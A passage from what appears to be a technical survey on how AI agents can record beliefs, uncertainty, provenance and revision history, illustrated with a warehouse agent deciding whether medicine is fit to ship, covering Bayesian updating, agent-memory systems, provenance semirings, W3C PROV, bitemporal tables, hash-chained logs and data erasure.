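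Even a correct belief state is enough only for choosing actions. A reviewer who finds the figure 0.0017 cannot tell which reports produced it. When the engineers discredit the sensor on Wednesday, the agent cannot remove the sensor's contribution using that figure alone. It has to return to the prior and repeat the calculation without the sensor's reports, so it also needs the original observations.

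Two recent systems keep some of this information. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, an agent memory that stores the probabilities before and after each change, along with the time and the text that prompted it. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues) tracks the stance of simulated debaters in log-odds and records the evidence behind each change. In the store example, the odds of being too warm start at 1 to 19, and each independent "cold" report multiplies them by 2/19. In log-odds, each report adds a fixed amount, so a reviewer can see the effect of each report separately.

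### Counting the same evidence twice

The figure of 0.0017 depends on the second report being independent of the first. Suppose the sensor froze after its first reading and has repeated "cold" ever since. The second report would then be "cold" whatever the temperature, so it provides no new evidence and the risk remains 0.0155. That is nine times the calculated figure and well above the threshold for shipping.

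More frequent reports make this error worse. If a sensor sends ten "cold" reports within a few seconds and the agent treats them as independent, the calculated risk falls to about one in 100 billion. If nine of them only repeat the first, the correct figure is still 0.0055.

A designer can address this by making the sensor's condition part of the state. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the sensor froze after the first reading. The second "cold" report then has a probability of 0.28 if the store is too warm and 0.96 if it is cold, so the risk is about 0.0046. This is just below the threshold, whereas the risk calculated by treating the readings as independent was well below it. The same problem arises when two documents are copied from a third, and detecting it requires a record of where each report came from.

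Some agent memories count repeats as new evidence by design. In BeliefMem, the system that Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, propose, each possible conclusion has its own score p. When an observation supports the conclusion with strength Δ, the score becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. This formula, called noisy-OR, treats each observation as another independent reason for the conclusion. If "the store is cold" enters at 0.7 and a frozen sensor repeats its report with a strength of 0.7, the score rises to 0.91, then 0.97, then the maximum. The rule for contradictions is just as blunt. A single observation that supports a rival conclusion lowers the score to 0.25, however much evidence the agent had accumulated.

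Probabilities also help less when the agent weighs every source equally. Singh tested Nous on 385 questions about long conversations and found that Bayesian correction did no better than keeping the latest value (69.6% against 72.5%, as judged by a language model). In 48 artificial scenarios with contradictory statements, Nous also received an estimate of each statement's reliability and scored 100%, compared with 67% for keeping the latest value and 90% for a language model that read every statement.

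The reliability estimates came from the wording, so "maybe" lowered them and "confirmed" raised them. In 12 further scenarios, the false statements were the confident ones, and Nous got all 12 scenarios wrong. Its advantage therefore depends on confident people usually being right, which Singh had built into most of the scenarios.

### When there are too many states to list

The warehouse calculation has two states. A record of 200 yes-or-no facts has about 10⁶⁰, far too many for a list of probabilities.

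One solution is a factored belief, which stores a separate probability for each fact. This needs only 200 numbers, but it doesn't record how facts are connected. If exactly one of batches X and Y is in the store, and each is equally likely, a factored belief records 0.5 for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25% chance that both are there and a 25% chance that neither is, although both outcomes are impossible. A dynamic Bayesian network reduces this problem by recording which facts influence which others, so that the agent calculates the probabilities of connected facts together and the rest separately.

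Particle filters instead keep a sample of complete states, called particles, each describing one way the whole warehouse might be. The program moves every particle forward using the transition model, gives more weight to those that fit the latest observation, and draws a new sample according to the weights. Since each particle has a definite place for both X and Y, the sample preserves the connection between them. But it can miss rare states, which is a serious weakness when the rare state is the one that spoils medicine. If the risk of a warm store is 0.0155, a random sample of 100 particles has about a 21% chance of containing none in which the store is too warm. The agent would then treat the danger as nonexistent until another prediction step happened to produce such a particle.

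BeliefMem lists only conclusions that some observation has supported. Liao and colleagues give the example of an agent whose calls to an online service keep timing out. An agent that stores only "the service has failed" will stop calling and never find out that the service was limiting how often it could call. BeliefMem can keep both explanations, with a score for each, which gives the agent a reason to try again later. The scores of rival explanations need not add up to 1. They could be 0.9 and 0.8, for example, so they should not be read as probabilities.

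### When the true state is missing from the model

Correction can only move probability among the states in the model. Suppose someone has disconnected the sensor, and its transmitter sends "cold" every hour by default. The model contains only the states "cold" and "too warm", and the calculation assumes that the sensor works as specified. As the hourly reports arrive, the calculated risk settles at about 0.0012, however long the store has been warm. Normalization always makes the two probabilities add up to 1, so their sum gives no sign that a state is missing.

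*Belief-State Engine* includes a check for observations that have zero probability in every state the model considers possible. The software cannot normalize the probabilities after such an observation, so it records the event and flags it for an operator. The disconnected sensor would never trigger this check, because "cold" is an ordinary report.

The total that the agent divides by when it normalizes is a better warning sign. This total is the probability the model gave to the observation before it arrived. A working sensor in a cold store should wrongly report "too warm" about one time in 20, so the probability of 100 consecutive "cold" reports is about 0.6%, and such a run is evidence against the model. An agent can notice the run if it saves these totals, but not if it saves only its latest belief state.

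Designers can also add states for ways the model might be wrong, as with the frozen sensor. This enlarges the belief state and requires someone to think of each fault in advance. A catch-all state called "something else" avoids that requirement, but the designer must then specify how likely each observation is in a situation nobody has described. When someone reports a new value, Nous adds it to the list with a small probability. This helps only if someone, such as a worker, reports "disconnected".

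### Probabilities, ranks and intervals

A reviewer has to understand an entry as well as trust the calculation behind it. After the second report, the agent could record the risk of a warm store in any of these forms:

| Form | Entry for "the store is too warm" | Compared with the 0.005 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0046, given a 20% chance of a frozen sensor | Just low enough to ship |
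| Interval | 0.0017 to 0.0155, depending on whether the sensor froze | Cannot decide without checking the sensor |
| Rank | Less plausible than "the store is cold" | Cannot say |

The single probability gives a clear answer, but it relies on the 20% figure, which may be a guess. The interval doesn't need that figure, and it shows that the decision depends on the sensor's condition. But it leaves the agent without an answer until someone checks the sensor, and intervals that allow for every doubt can become too wide to use.

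Ranks require the least information from whoever supplies them. Belief revision uses rankings of possible worlds, which are enough to determine what an agent should believe after a revision. Ranks alone are not enough to set a limit on risk, because "less plausible than cold" could describe a probability of either 0.0155 or 0.0017.

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records likelihood in words. It divides an agent into two language models. One writes short claims about the world and labels each one confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The other chooses actions based on those claims and the latest observation. People can read these labels easily, but the scale ranks "unknown" below "doubtful" and assigns it a probability of about 0, even though "unknown" means there is no evidence either way and "doubtful" means there is evidence against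 the claim. A batch that nobody has checked would therefore look almost certainly unfit.

For a numerical entry, the record should also state what information the number is based on. Monday's entry about Batch 12 had a confidence of 0.95. In this section's example, the probability that the store was cold is 0.95 before taking the sensor's report into account and 0.9945 afterwards. A reviewer who sees only "0.95" cannot tell whether the agent had used the sensor's report.

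### Whether agents do better with explicit uncertainty

An explicit belief should help most when an agent has to choose between acting and finding out more. The Tiger problem, a standard test, isolates this choice by putting a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After one growl, opening the better door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two growls from the same side, the agent is 97% sure and the expected value rises to about +6.7, so listening again is worth losing a point.

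*Belief-State Engine* tried this with GPT-4o. When given the calculated probabilities, the model listened an average of 1.45 times per game and opened the safe door in 38 of 40 games. When it saw only the latest observation, or kept its own description of its beliefs in ordinary language, it always opened a door immediately and in each case succeeded in 32 games. A second run of the engine with the same settings succeeded in only 21 of 25 games (84%), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

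On a larger task, in which a computer network had 64 possible states, the differences in reward were small enough to be due to chance. The simulated network did not change over time, so the task did not test the prediction step. The study also ran only two of its six planned comparisons, leaving out the classical planning programs.

With the "belief-based world models" of Kumar and colleagues, an agent can query the current state as well as predict what an action would do. They illustrate the difference with a car changing lanes. The maneuver may go well in a simulation that happened to include an empty blind spot, but a query about the current state would show that nobody has checked the blind spot, so the driver should look first.

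In the household and science games, the group compared the full belief with a version that remembered past observations but stored nothing about places the agent had not searched. When queried about an object the agent hadn't found, the memory-only version returned that the object had not been observed yet, while the full belief listed where it might be. Agents with the full belief consistently did better. Part of this advantage probably came from the built-in knowledge of where objects can start.

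A further experiment tested what the probabilities add to a list of possibilities. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld, the household game, so that objects were much more likely to start in some places than others. Some agents received the possible places with their probabilities, and others received only the places, in random order. Both groups completed similar numbers of tasks within the limit, but the agents with probabilities finished sooner because they searched the likely places first. A list without probabilities may therefore be enough when an agent has time to check many places, but an agent with time for only one check needs to know which place is most likely.

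The strongest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could already complete most tasks in the household and science games, and beliefs made it only slightly more efficient. It had more room to improve in BabyAI, the grid-world game, and gained substantially there. Without beliefs, it failed a household task that involved heating an egg, which the game had placed in the garbage can. It used up its moves searching the fridge, shelves and drawers. With beliefs, it received a hand-built list of possible places that included the garbage can, and it found the egg. If the list had omitted the garbage can, it would have directed the model to the wrong places. These results show that accurate beliefs are useful, but not that an agent can learn them for itself.

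BeliefMem builds its beliefs from experience. Liao and colleagues report that it completed 59.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best competing memory system and 22.4% with no memory. When they had it store single conclusions instead of scored alternatives, it completed 28.7%, a drop much larger than its lead over the best competitor.

Agent-BRACE learns to write its beliefs through trial and error. With two small language models, it succeeded in an average of 72.8% and 79.3% of tasks across three text games, compared with 58.3% and 74.0% for similarly trained agents that acted directly from the history. Reducing the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered the averages to 68.3% and 65.3%, which suggests that the intermediate degrees of certainty are useful. With the better of the two models, however, the agent that acted directly outperformed Agent-BRACE in the cooking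 game, 75.5% to 69.0%.

These systems assume that whatever writes the beliefs keeps the important information. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it does not. After each step, a language model rewrites a short description of its beliefs, then chooses an action from that description alone. In five games and dialogue tasks, this lowered success rates in many settings compared with using the full history, by as much as 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

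The descriptions still recorded beliefs, but they were not sufficient summaries of the history because they omitted facts, drew wrong conclusions and sometimes included events that had never happened. In one code-guessing game, a model wrongly assumed that no digit could appear twice. Such errors passed from each description to the next until a contradictory observation exposed them, often after the agent had wasted too many turns. A model with the full history could catch the mistake earlier by going back to the original clues.

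Lidayan and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding a model during training for the content of its beliefs as well as for winning. In a game about finding a three-character code, software could calculate exactly which characters were still possible at each position and compare them with the model's description. A small model trained this way made slightly fewer wrong guesses than one given the full history (9.0 against 9.7) and used 60% less memory. In a programming task, where beliefs could not be checked against an exact answer, the researchers rewarded beliefs from which the model could reconstruct the user's latest message. This narrowed the gap, but the model still passed fewer tests than one given the full history (47.9% against 51.9%).

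### Whether the stated confidence is right

Probabilities are calibrated if, among all the claims given a probability of 0.9, about 90% are true. A Bayes filter produces calibrated probabilities when its models are correct. Probabilities from a language model have no such guarantee, and Liao and colleagues describe BeliefMem's scores as uncalibrated. BeliefMem restricts every new score to between 0.7 and 0.9, so a conclusion that the model rated at 0.3 is stored with a score of 0.7. In one test, the true conclusion had the highest score in 87.7% of cases, which makes the scores useful for ranking alternatives, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 30% risk of error.

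Agent-BRACE's highest-confidence labels are reliable. At least 95% of claims labeled "confirmed" were true, as were at least 91% of those labeled "almost certain". The lower labels understated how likely claims were to be true. Early on, 84% of claims labeled "possible" and 68% of those labeled "unknown" were true.

The Brier score is a common overall measure. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Agent-BRACE's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over the course of a game, which is still worse than always answering 0.5. The score is high partly because "unknown" was treated as a probability of 0, although many of those claims were true. The language model used to check whether claims were true had also supplied rewards during training, so the good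 results for "confirmed" may partly reflect claims written to be marked true by that model.

Elsewhere, overconfidence is more common. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), groups of language models rated a small set of statements, and their average confidence exceeded their accuracy in all four scenarios. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) found a more extreme case in a chess variant where each player can secretly change which piece the opponent must capture to win. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the crucial piece was. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the crucial one, and it was right once.

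This model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had also been by far the worst calibrated of 15 in an earlier comparison, so its score is a poor guide to models in general. The way the events were selected matters too. An opponent's piece is often easy to capture precisely because it isn't the crucial one, and the few entries an agent acts on can be much less accurate than its entries as a whole. A warehouse should therefore check calibration separately for the entries that led to shipments. (Whether the agent's choice of action follows its stated belief is a further question.)

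Training can improve an agent's probability estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent at each step using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score for reporting one's honest probability. This produced a reliable early signal of whether the agent would complete its task. But an agent that correctly predicts it will get the truck loaded on time may still be wrong about the temperature of the store.

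Entries can also be well calibrated without being useful. If one store in 20 is too warm, an agent that writes 0.05 in every entry is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a dangerous store from a safe one. Very small probabilities are hard to check. At a risk of 0.0017, a warehouse should expect one warm store in about 600 shipments, so it would need records of thousands of shipments to tell whether the figure was right.

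## Recording where a fact came from and when it was believed

To check whether a risk estimate of 0.0017 was right, a warehouse needs records of past shipments that preserve what the agent believed at the time and what it based that belief on. Database researchers have worked on both problems for decades. Provenance methods link an answer to the data behind it. Bitemporal storage tracks both when a fact was true and when the database recorded it, so the old answer remains available after someone corrects it.

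### Why, where and how

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) connects interest in provenance to the internet. People used to trust a database because they trusted whoever controlled its contents. Nobody controls how online data is copied, moved and combined, so users need another way to judge whether to trust it.

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, introduced two ways of tracing an item in the result of a database query. Why-provenance lists the sets of source entries that are each enough to produce the item. If the warehouse has a second thermometer, the why-provenance of "Batch 12 is fit" is

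{{sensor reading, rule}, {second thermometer reading, rule}}

This has the same form as de Kleer's assumption labels. An older method, lineage, merges all the sources into one set, {sensor reading, second thermometer reading, rule}. After Wednesday, a reviewer with only that set could see that one of the three sources had failed, but not whether the other two were enough.

Where-provenance is the location from which a value was copied. The number 5 in the temperature entry was copied from one cell of the sensor's log. The word "fit" has no where-provenance, because the agent computed it. Where-provenance also depends on how a programmer wrote the query. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, a travel agency's name appears in two tables, and two queries that always return the same result copy the name from different tables. The difference matters if someone later finds a spelling mistake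 in one of the tables.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, replaced the sets with an algebraic expression. Each source entry gets a letter, multiplication joins entries that a conclusion needs together, and addition joins alternatives. Let s be the sensor's reading, t the second thermometer's reading and r the 8 °C rule. The provenance of "Batch 12 is fit" is then

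s × r + t × r

Software can evaluate this expression for several purposes by changing what the letters and the two operations mean. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) gives the rules for trust and access below. The starting values are illustrative. Setting s to 0 removes the sensor as a source.

| Purpose | × means | + means | Values of s, t, r | Monday | Wednesday, with s = 0 |
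|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | And | Or | True, true, true | True | True |
| Number of derivations | Multiply | Add | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trust level | Multiply | Take the higher | 0.95, 0.8, 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Who may read it | Take the stricter | Take the less strict | Public, confidential, public | Public | Confidential |

The last row matters for access control, because if only the second thermometer's confidential log still supports the conclusion, someone without access to that log should no longer see the conclusion.

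A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey most of the usual rules of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction. One of those rules is that s × r + t × r equals (s + t) × r. Databases rearrange queries to run them faster. Green and colleagues prove that a list of standard rearrangements preserves these annotations only if the annotations form a semiring in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. They also prove that evaluating the finished expression gives the same result as carrying the values through the query from the beginning. A record can therefore store the expression once, and a reviewer can decide later what to calculate from it.

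It is easy to mistake the number of derivations for the amount of evidence. A query that needlessly looks up the same reading twice returns the same answer with a longer expression. Cheney and colleagues give an example in which a redundant condition turns t into t² + t × t′, which increases the number of derivations without any new measurement.

The trust level in the table isn't a probability, since a second thermometer that agrees with the first leaves it at 0.95. But the expression helps with calculating probabilities because it shows which sources the alternatives share. Suppose the rule is 90% reliable. The two arguments then have probabilities of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and combining them as if they were independent gives about 0.96. This is too high because both arguments need the rule. If the thermometers err independently, (s + t) × r gives the correct figure of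 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89.

Without subtraction, the algebra cannot express that a conclusion depends on something being absent. For example, if the agent trusted the sensor because no fault had been reported, no product or sum of existing entries expresses that reason. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (2011) concludes that no single way of extending the method to such queries is likely to suit them all, and in 2017 Tannen still listed negative information as unsolved. Doyle's truth maintenance system handles this case with its OUT lists, so a record that uses defaults needs something similar alongside the algebra.

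### The warehouse entry in PROV

A warehouse record also draws on devices, people and programs outside the database, and other organizations may need to read its provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published *PROV-DM* (2013) as a common model for exchanging provenance. It describes what happened in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a reading. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent, such as a person, organization or program, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

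Monday's entry about Batch 12, reduced to the first sensor and the rule, looks like this in PROV's text notation:

```
entity(wh:reading1, [wh:celsius="5"])
entity(wh:rule8)
entity(wh:batch12fit)
activity(wh:assess1)
agent(wh:sensor)
agent(wh:shippingAgent)
used(wh:assess1, wh:reading1, -)
used(wh:assess1, wh:rule8, -)
wasGeneratedBy(wh:batch12fit, wh:assess1, -)
wasDerivedFrom(wh:batch12fit, wh:reading1)
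wasAttributedTo(wh:reading1, wh:sensor)
wasAssociatedWith(wh:assess1, wh:shippingAgent, -)
```

The prefix "wh" marks names that the warehouse chose, and a dash stands for an optional detail, such as a time. Together, the lines describe an assessment that used the reading and the rule and generated the entry. They also record that the warehouse agent was responsible for the assessment and the sensor for the reading.

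W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) follows a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The newspaper, a chart company and a government agency each supply part of the provenance. Because all three use the same model, the blogger can trace the article back to the chart, the step that grouped the figures by region, the original dataset, and the employee who did the work.

Two entities can be involved in the same activity without either deriving from the other. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it. The activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, software can automatically log which entries a language model received before it wrote "the batch is fit", but deciding which of them the conclusion came from takes further judgement, and PROV does not specify how to do this. Even a correct derivation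 link may record only influence rather than support. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it.

PROV's core covers only some parts of a belief record's entry. Its times record when things were made and used, so a designer has to add valid time as an extra attribute, along with confidence. If the agent had used both thermometers, two "used" lines would not show that either reading was enough on its own. PROV also uses "revision" for any new version of an original, whether it corrects a mistake or reflects a change in the world. However, each revision is a new entity, which suits a record that never overwrites anything.

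### Two kinds of time

A bitemporal database, one that stores both valid time and transaction time, keeps apart three answers about Monday that are easy to confuse:

| Question | The sensor | The store's temperature |
|---|---|---|
| What was true on Monday? | Out of calibration, according to the engineers | Nobody ever found out |
| What did the record contain about Monday on Tuesday? | Accurate | 5 °C |
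| What did it contain about Monday after Wednesday's correction? | Out of calibration | No active entry |

The first row concerns the world state, and the other two come from stored entries. Here are the rows for the sensor and the cooling, with illustrative times:

| Row | Statement | Valid from | Valid to | In the record from | In the record to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sensor is accurate | Monday 09:00 | No end set | Monday 09:02 | Wednesday 14:00 |
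| 2 | The sensor is out of calibration | Sunday 00:00 | No end set | Wednesday 14:00 | No end set |
| 3 | The cooling is running | Monday 09:00 | No end set | Monday 09:02 | Thursday 12:05 |
| 4 | The cooling is running | Monday 09:00 | Thursday 12:00 | Thursday 12:05 | No end set |
| 5 | The cooling has failed | Thursday 12:00 | No end set | Thursday 12:05 | No end set |

An as-of query supplies two times, v for the moment in the world and t for the moment in the record's history. It returns the rows for which

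valid from ≤ v < valid to, and in the record from ≤ t < in the record to

When v is noon on Monday and t is noon on Tuesday, the query about the sensor returns row 1. Changing t to Thursday while keeping v the same returns row 2. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* notes, drawing on the database literature, that the two kinds of time are independent, so a record can contain next week's delivery or a correction to a fact that stopped being true long ago.

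Rows 3 and 4 contain the same statement but differ in when it stopped being true. If the agent had written Thursday's end time into row 3, a query about what the record contained on Wednesday would return a failure that had not yet happened. A strict bitemporal store therefore closes the old row and adds a new one even for an ordinary update.

Overwriting a row loses more, because it erases what the agent previously believed. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent changes the sensor's status from "accurate" to "out of calibration" in the existing row and sets the row's valid time to start on Sunday. On Friday, a manager looking into Tuesday's shipment would find that the sensor had been faulty since Sunday and that the agent shipped the medicine anyway. The agent would seem to have ignored a known fault, even though its record on Tuesday still listed the sensor as accurate.

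Transaction time also deserves more trust than valid time. In the store that Niksarli and Baheti built, the database's clock sets the transaction time, while the calling program supplies the valid time, which can be wrong like any other claim. The SQL:2011 database standard includes queries that use these times, but Niksarli and Baheti find that most applications still make little use of them.

### Logs that reveal tampering

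A bitemporal table keeps old versions only if nobody with access to the database edits them. An append-only log refuses changes to old entries, but an administrator can usually get around the refusal. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and finding a second text with the same code is infeasible in practice. The log stores with each entry e a code that also covers the code before it:

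hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone later changes Monday's entry from "the sensor is accurate" to "the sensor has not been checked", the code for that entry no longer matches. Correcting that code breaks the next one, and so on to the end of the log. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code. To guard against this, the warehouse can send the latest code each evening to someone outside its control, such as a regulator. Any later change to an entry that the code covers can then be detected.

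A matching chain proves that an entry existed when the outsider received the code and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the entry was true when it was written. The entry "The sensor reported 5 °C" would pass every check, whatever the temperature was. The chain also doesn't reveal events that the agent never logged.

Agent developers seem to have made little use of records that reveal tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and finds few reports of such records. It treats protection against modification as a separate property from what a trace contains.

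### Agent memories with a history

Zep is a memory service for language-model agents, and its engine, Graphiti, stores facts as links in a graph with both kinds of time. According to *post-graph-rag*, which describes a similar engine, Graphiti ends an old link when a language model judges that a new one contradicts it. In *post-graph-rag*, the developer instead lists relations that cannot hold together, such as "ally of" and "enemy of", and the relation from the later document replaces the earlier one without a call to a model. This takes less computation and gives repeatable results, but if a delayed report about Monday arrived after Thursday's news, a rule based only on document order would replace the newer information with the older. The *post-graph-rag* engine also treats a relation with no stated period as always valid, which is reasonable for a person's birthplace but risky for the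 state of a cold store.

On LongMemEval, a test with 500 questions about long chat histories, *post-graph-rag* answered 94.0% correctly, compared with a published 71.2% for Zep. The two systems used different language models (gemini-3.6-flash and gpt-4o), so the gap doesn't show which memory system is better. Storing dates helps little unless the model sees them. With the same stored graph, *post-graph-rag*'s accuracy on questions about time was 88.1% when the model saw each fact's period of validity and 49.6% when it didn't.

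#### Keeping the fact that lost

When two entries conflict, a memory has to choose between them or leave the matter open. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, defines a conflict as two entries that agree on the subject and the property, differ in the value, and have overlapping valid times. TOKI describes four strategies that deployed memories already use. Suppose the sensor reported 5 °C on Monday and the second thermometer 11 °C:

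| Strategy | What decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | The time of writing | The later report |
| Evidence-weighted merge | Confidence scores | The report with the higher score |
| Await confirmation | A person | No choice until an engineer answers |
| Policy rule | A rule written in advance | The warmer reading, for example |

Whichever strategy applies, TOKI puts the winner in the current entries and the loser in an audit row, which also records the provenance of both, the strategy and the time. Ordinary searches skip audit rows, but a reviewer can query them separately.

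If two processes read the same entry at the same time and each writes a change, the second write can overwrite the first without taking it into account. Databases offer increasing levels of protection against this, called isolation levels, and TOKI also specifies the level each strategy needs.

A language model that judges conflicts between facts may also pick a different winner when it sees the same conflict again. TOKI stores each verdict under a key made from the facts the model saw, the prompt, and the model's name and settings, so a repeated question returns the stored verdict. Wang proves, within a formal model of database operations, that repeatable decisions require a log of this kind. Like a hash chain, the log makes a decision traceable but doesn't show whether it was right.

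Wang compared eight systems on three failures: verdicts that change on a second run, confidence scores corrupted by simultaneous writes, and the loss of overwritten facts. Of the systems that used a language model as judge, only TOKI avoided all three. One other system avoided them by having no such judge. On one part of LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, the audit rows changed accuracy by 86 percentage points, and removing TOKI's typed memory layer lowered it by 49 points on 1,444 questions. Both tests compare TOKI with a reduced version of itself. The comparison with other memory systems was too small to show an advantage, and Wang claims none.

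TOKI's own example shows a problem that an audit row doesn't solve. Alice is recorded as having taken penicillin since March, and in April another writer enters amoxicillin. TOKI treats the two entries as a conflict, but the first may have been a mistake, a doctor may have changed the prescription, or Alice may take both. If the prescription changed, penicillin is still the right answer for March. But TOKI ends the transaction time of the losing entry, so an ordinary search in May would no longer return it. A reviewer can still recover the entry from the audit row, but the agent may give the wrong answer about March.

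#### Searching the past

Niksarli and Baheti tested their bitemporal store on 60 LongMemEval questions, ten of each type, and counted a search as successful if the answer appeared in the first ten memories returned. Searching only current memories succeeded on 46.7% of the questions. For two of the six types, they also tested time-travel retrieval, which searches all versions of the memories and keeps those valid on a given date.

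Time travel helped with neither kind of question. On questions about facts that had changed, both methods succeeded 80% of the time, because the latest value was still valid on the date in question. On questions about dates and durations, the success rate fell from 50% when searching current memories to 37.5% with time travel. Two of those ten questions were about a date before the relevant memory existed, and time travel correctly returned nothing. On the other eight, searching current memories succeeded five times and time travel three times. With so few questions, a difference of two could easily be chance.

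Niksarli and Baheti's explanation for this is that the program first fetches the 100 versions most similar to the question and only then removes those with the wrong dates. Old versions take up some of those 100 places, and the ranking of the remaining versions ignores time, so the right memory can fall below tenth place. They suggest ranking the remaining versions partly by how close their dates are to the requested date.

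The test provides little evidence about the query an auditor would run. The agent's time-travel tool filters by valid time alone, so an agent can ask what was true last spring but not what the record contained then. The store also keeps only what users wrote, on the assumption that the assistant's answers can be regenerated, and the success rate on questions about what the assistant had said was 20%. A memory with this policy would keep the sensor's report but drop the agent's own conclusion, "Batch 12 is fit", which led to the shipment.

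### What a summary leaves out

Agents often condense old entries to save space. Suppose the warehouse agent replaces 120 hourly readings with "the store stayed cold from Sunday to Thursday morning". Even if the summary is accurate, when the engineers discredit one of the two thermometers, nobody can tell which readings it depended on, or how much of it would still hold without the discredited ones. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing can remove the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, while the summary still does well on general tests of recall. They also warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence if searches rank it higher.

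For numerical summaries, a mathematical remedy exists. An ordinary provenance expression lists which entries contributed but not the value each one supplied, a limit that *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) illustrates with a worked query. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extends the method to such cases by keeping each value attached to its source. If three readings x, y and z were 4, 5 and 7 °C, the highest temperature is

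x ⊗ 4 + y ⊗ 5 + z ⊗ 7

where ⊗ attaches a value to its source and + takes the higher of two values. The result is 7 °C. If the engineers discredit the third reading, software sets z to 0 and the highest remaining temperature is 5 °C.

No such calculation applies to a sentence that a language model wrote after reading 120 entries. The model can cite all 120 as sources, but that records only lineage, so withdrawing any one of them puts the whole sentence in doubt. It can instead cite only the most important entries, but it may miss some. It is safest to treat the sentence as a derived entry, keep the originals, and have the agent regenerate the sentence when one of them changes.

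Some evidence suggests that originals are worth keeping for ordinary use too. *post-graph-rag* cites an experiment by Rusu and colleagues in which a graph of facts extracted from conversations scored 0.454 on LongMemEval, against 0.536 for a plain search of the text. The graph did better only on questions about time. Its lower overall score was attributed to replacing the text with extracted facts, which lost details that some questions needed.

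### The cost of keeping everything

Provenance takes up space. The number of source sets that could justify a result can grow exponentially with the size of a database, but the methods above store a much smaller selection. Tannen reports an overhead of about 30% for ORCHESTRA, a data-sharing system that stores its provenance as a graph. A designer can save more space by recording less. Dropping repeated uses from an expression leaves why-provenance, and merging the alternatives leaves lineage. Each step rules out some later calculations. For example, lineage alone is not enough to work out whether the batch is still fit without the sensor.

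Version history grows with every change. In Niksarli and Baheti's store, each version includes 1,024 numbers that the software uses to search by meaning. At four bytes per number, a sensor that creates a new version every minute would add about 2 gigabytes of these numbers a year. That takes little storage, but half a million versions of one temperature would worsen the crowding in time-travel searches. A warehouse could keep the raw readings in a log and add a version to the record only when the temperature changes by a meaningful amount.

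### History against deletion

A more serious conflict arises with personal data, which people have a right to have erased, with exceptions, under laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. TOKI counts the loss of an overwritten fact as a failure, and its example of such a fact is a patient's medication. If Alice asks for that entry to be erased, she is asking for a loss that TOKI is designed to prevent. Niksarli and Baheti wanted a memory that keeps health notes and private messages on the user's own machine, but their store retains even deleted memories.

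Erasing the original may not be enough, because copies survive in summaries, search indexes and backups. Ding and colleagues list five properties that a persistent memory should preserve, one of which is that a deletion spreads to everything derived from the deleted item. Provenance helps with this because the links from a conclusion to its sources can also be followed from a source to everything that used it. A summary that has lost its links to its sources is hard to clean or correct.

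Deleting an entry from a hash chain makes the chain fail its check. The warehouse can avoid this by putting only a hash of each entry in the chain and keeping the text elsewhere, where it can be deleted without affecting the chain. If there are few possible entries, someone can still work out the text from its hash. For example, anyone with a list of the 40 staff names can hash each name and look for a match. Mixing a random number into each text before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the text, prevents this. The warehouse can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which makes the copies in backups unreadable too.

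*post-graph-rag* can keep each customer's data in its own section of the database, which an operator can remove with one command. This helps when a customer leaves, but not when one worker asks for a name to be removed from a shared warehouse record.

Someone must then decide what happens to the conclusions. Suppose a worker's signed report was the only evidence that Batch 12 stayed in the cold store overnight, and the worker later has the report erased. In the algebra of provenance, 0 stands for an absent source and 1 for data that the system doesn't track. Setting the report to 0 would withdraw "Batch 12 is fit", although nothing has cast doubt on it. Setting it to 1 keeps the conclusion and removes the link to the worker, but a reviewer can no longer check what the conclusion rested on. For a conclusion about a batch, using 1 seems better, with a note that part of the support was erased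 and on what date. If the conclusion is about the worker, it must be erased too.

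## How entries get written, and how errors and planted facts get in

In a warehouse, a person or program writes entries by turning sensor signals, delivery notes and hurried messages from staff into statements that the record can hold. For decades, people did this work, and its cost was a standard objection to explicit records.

### Cyc and the cost of writing by hand

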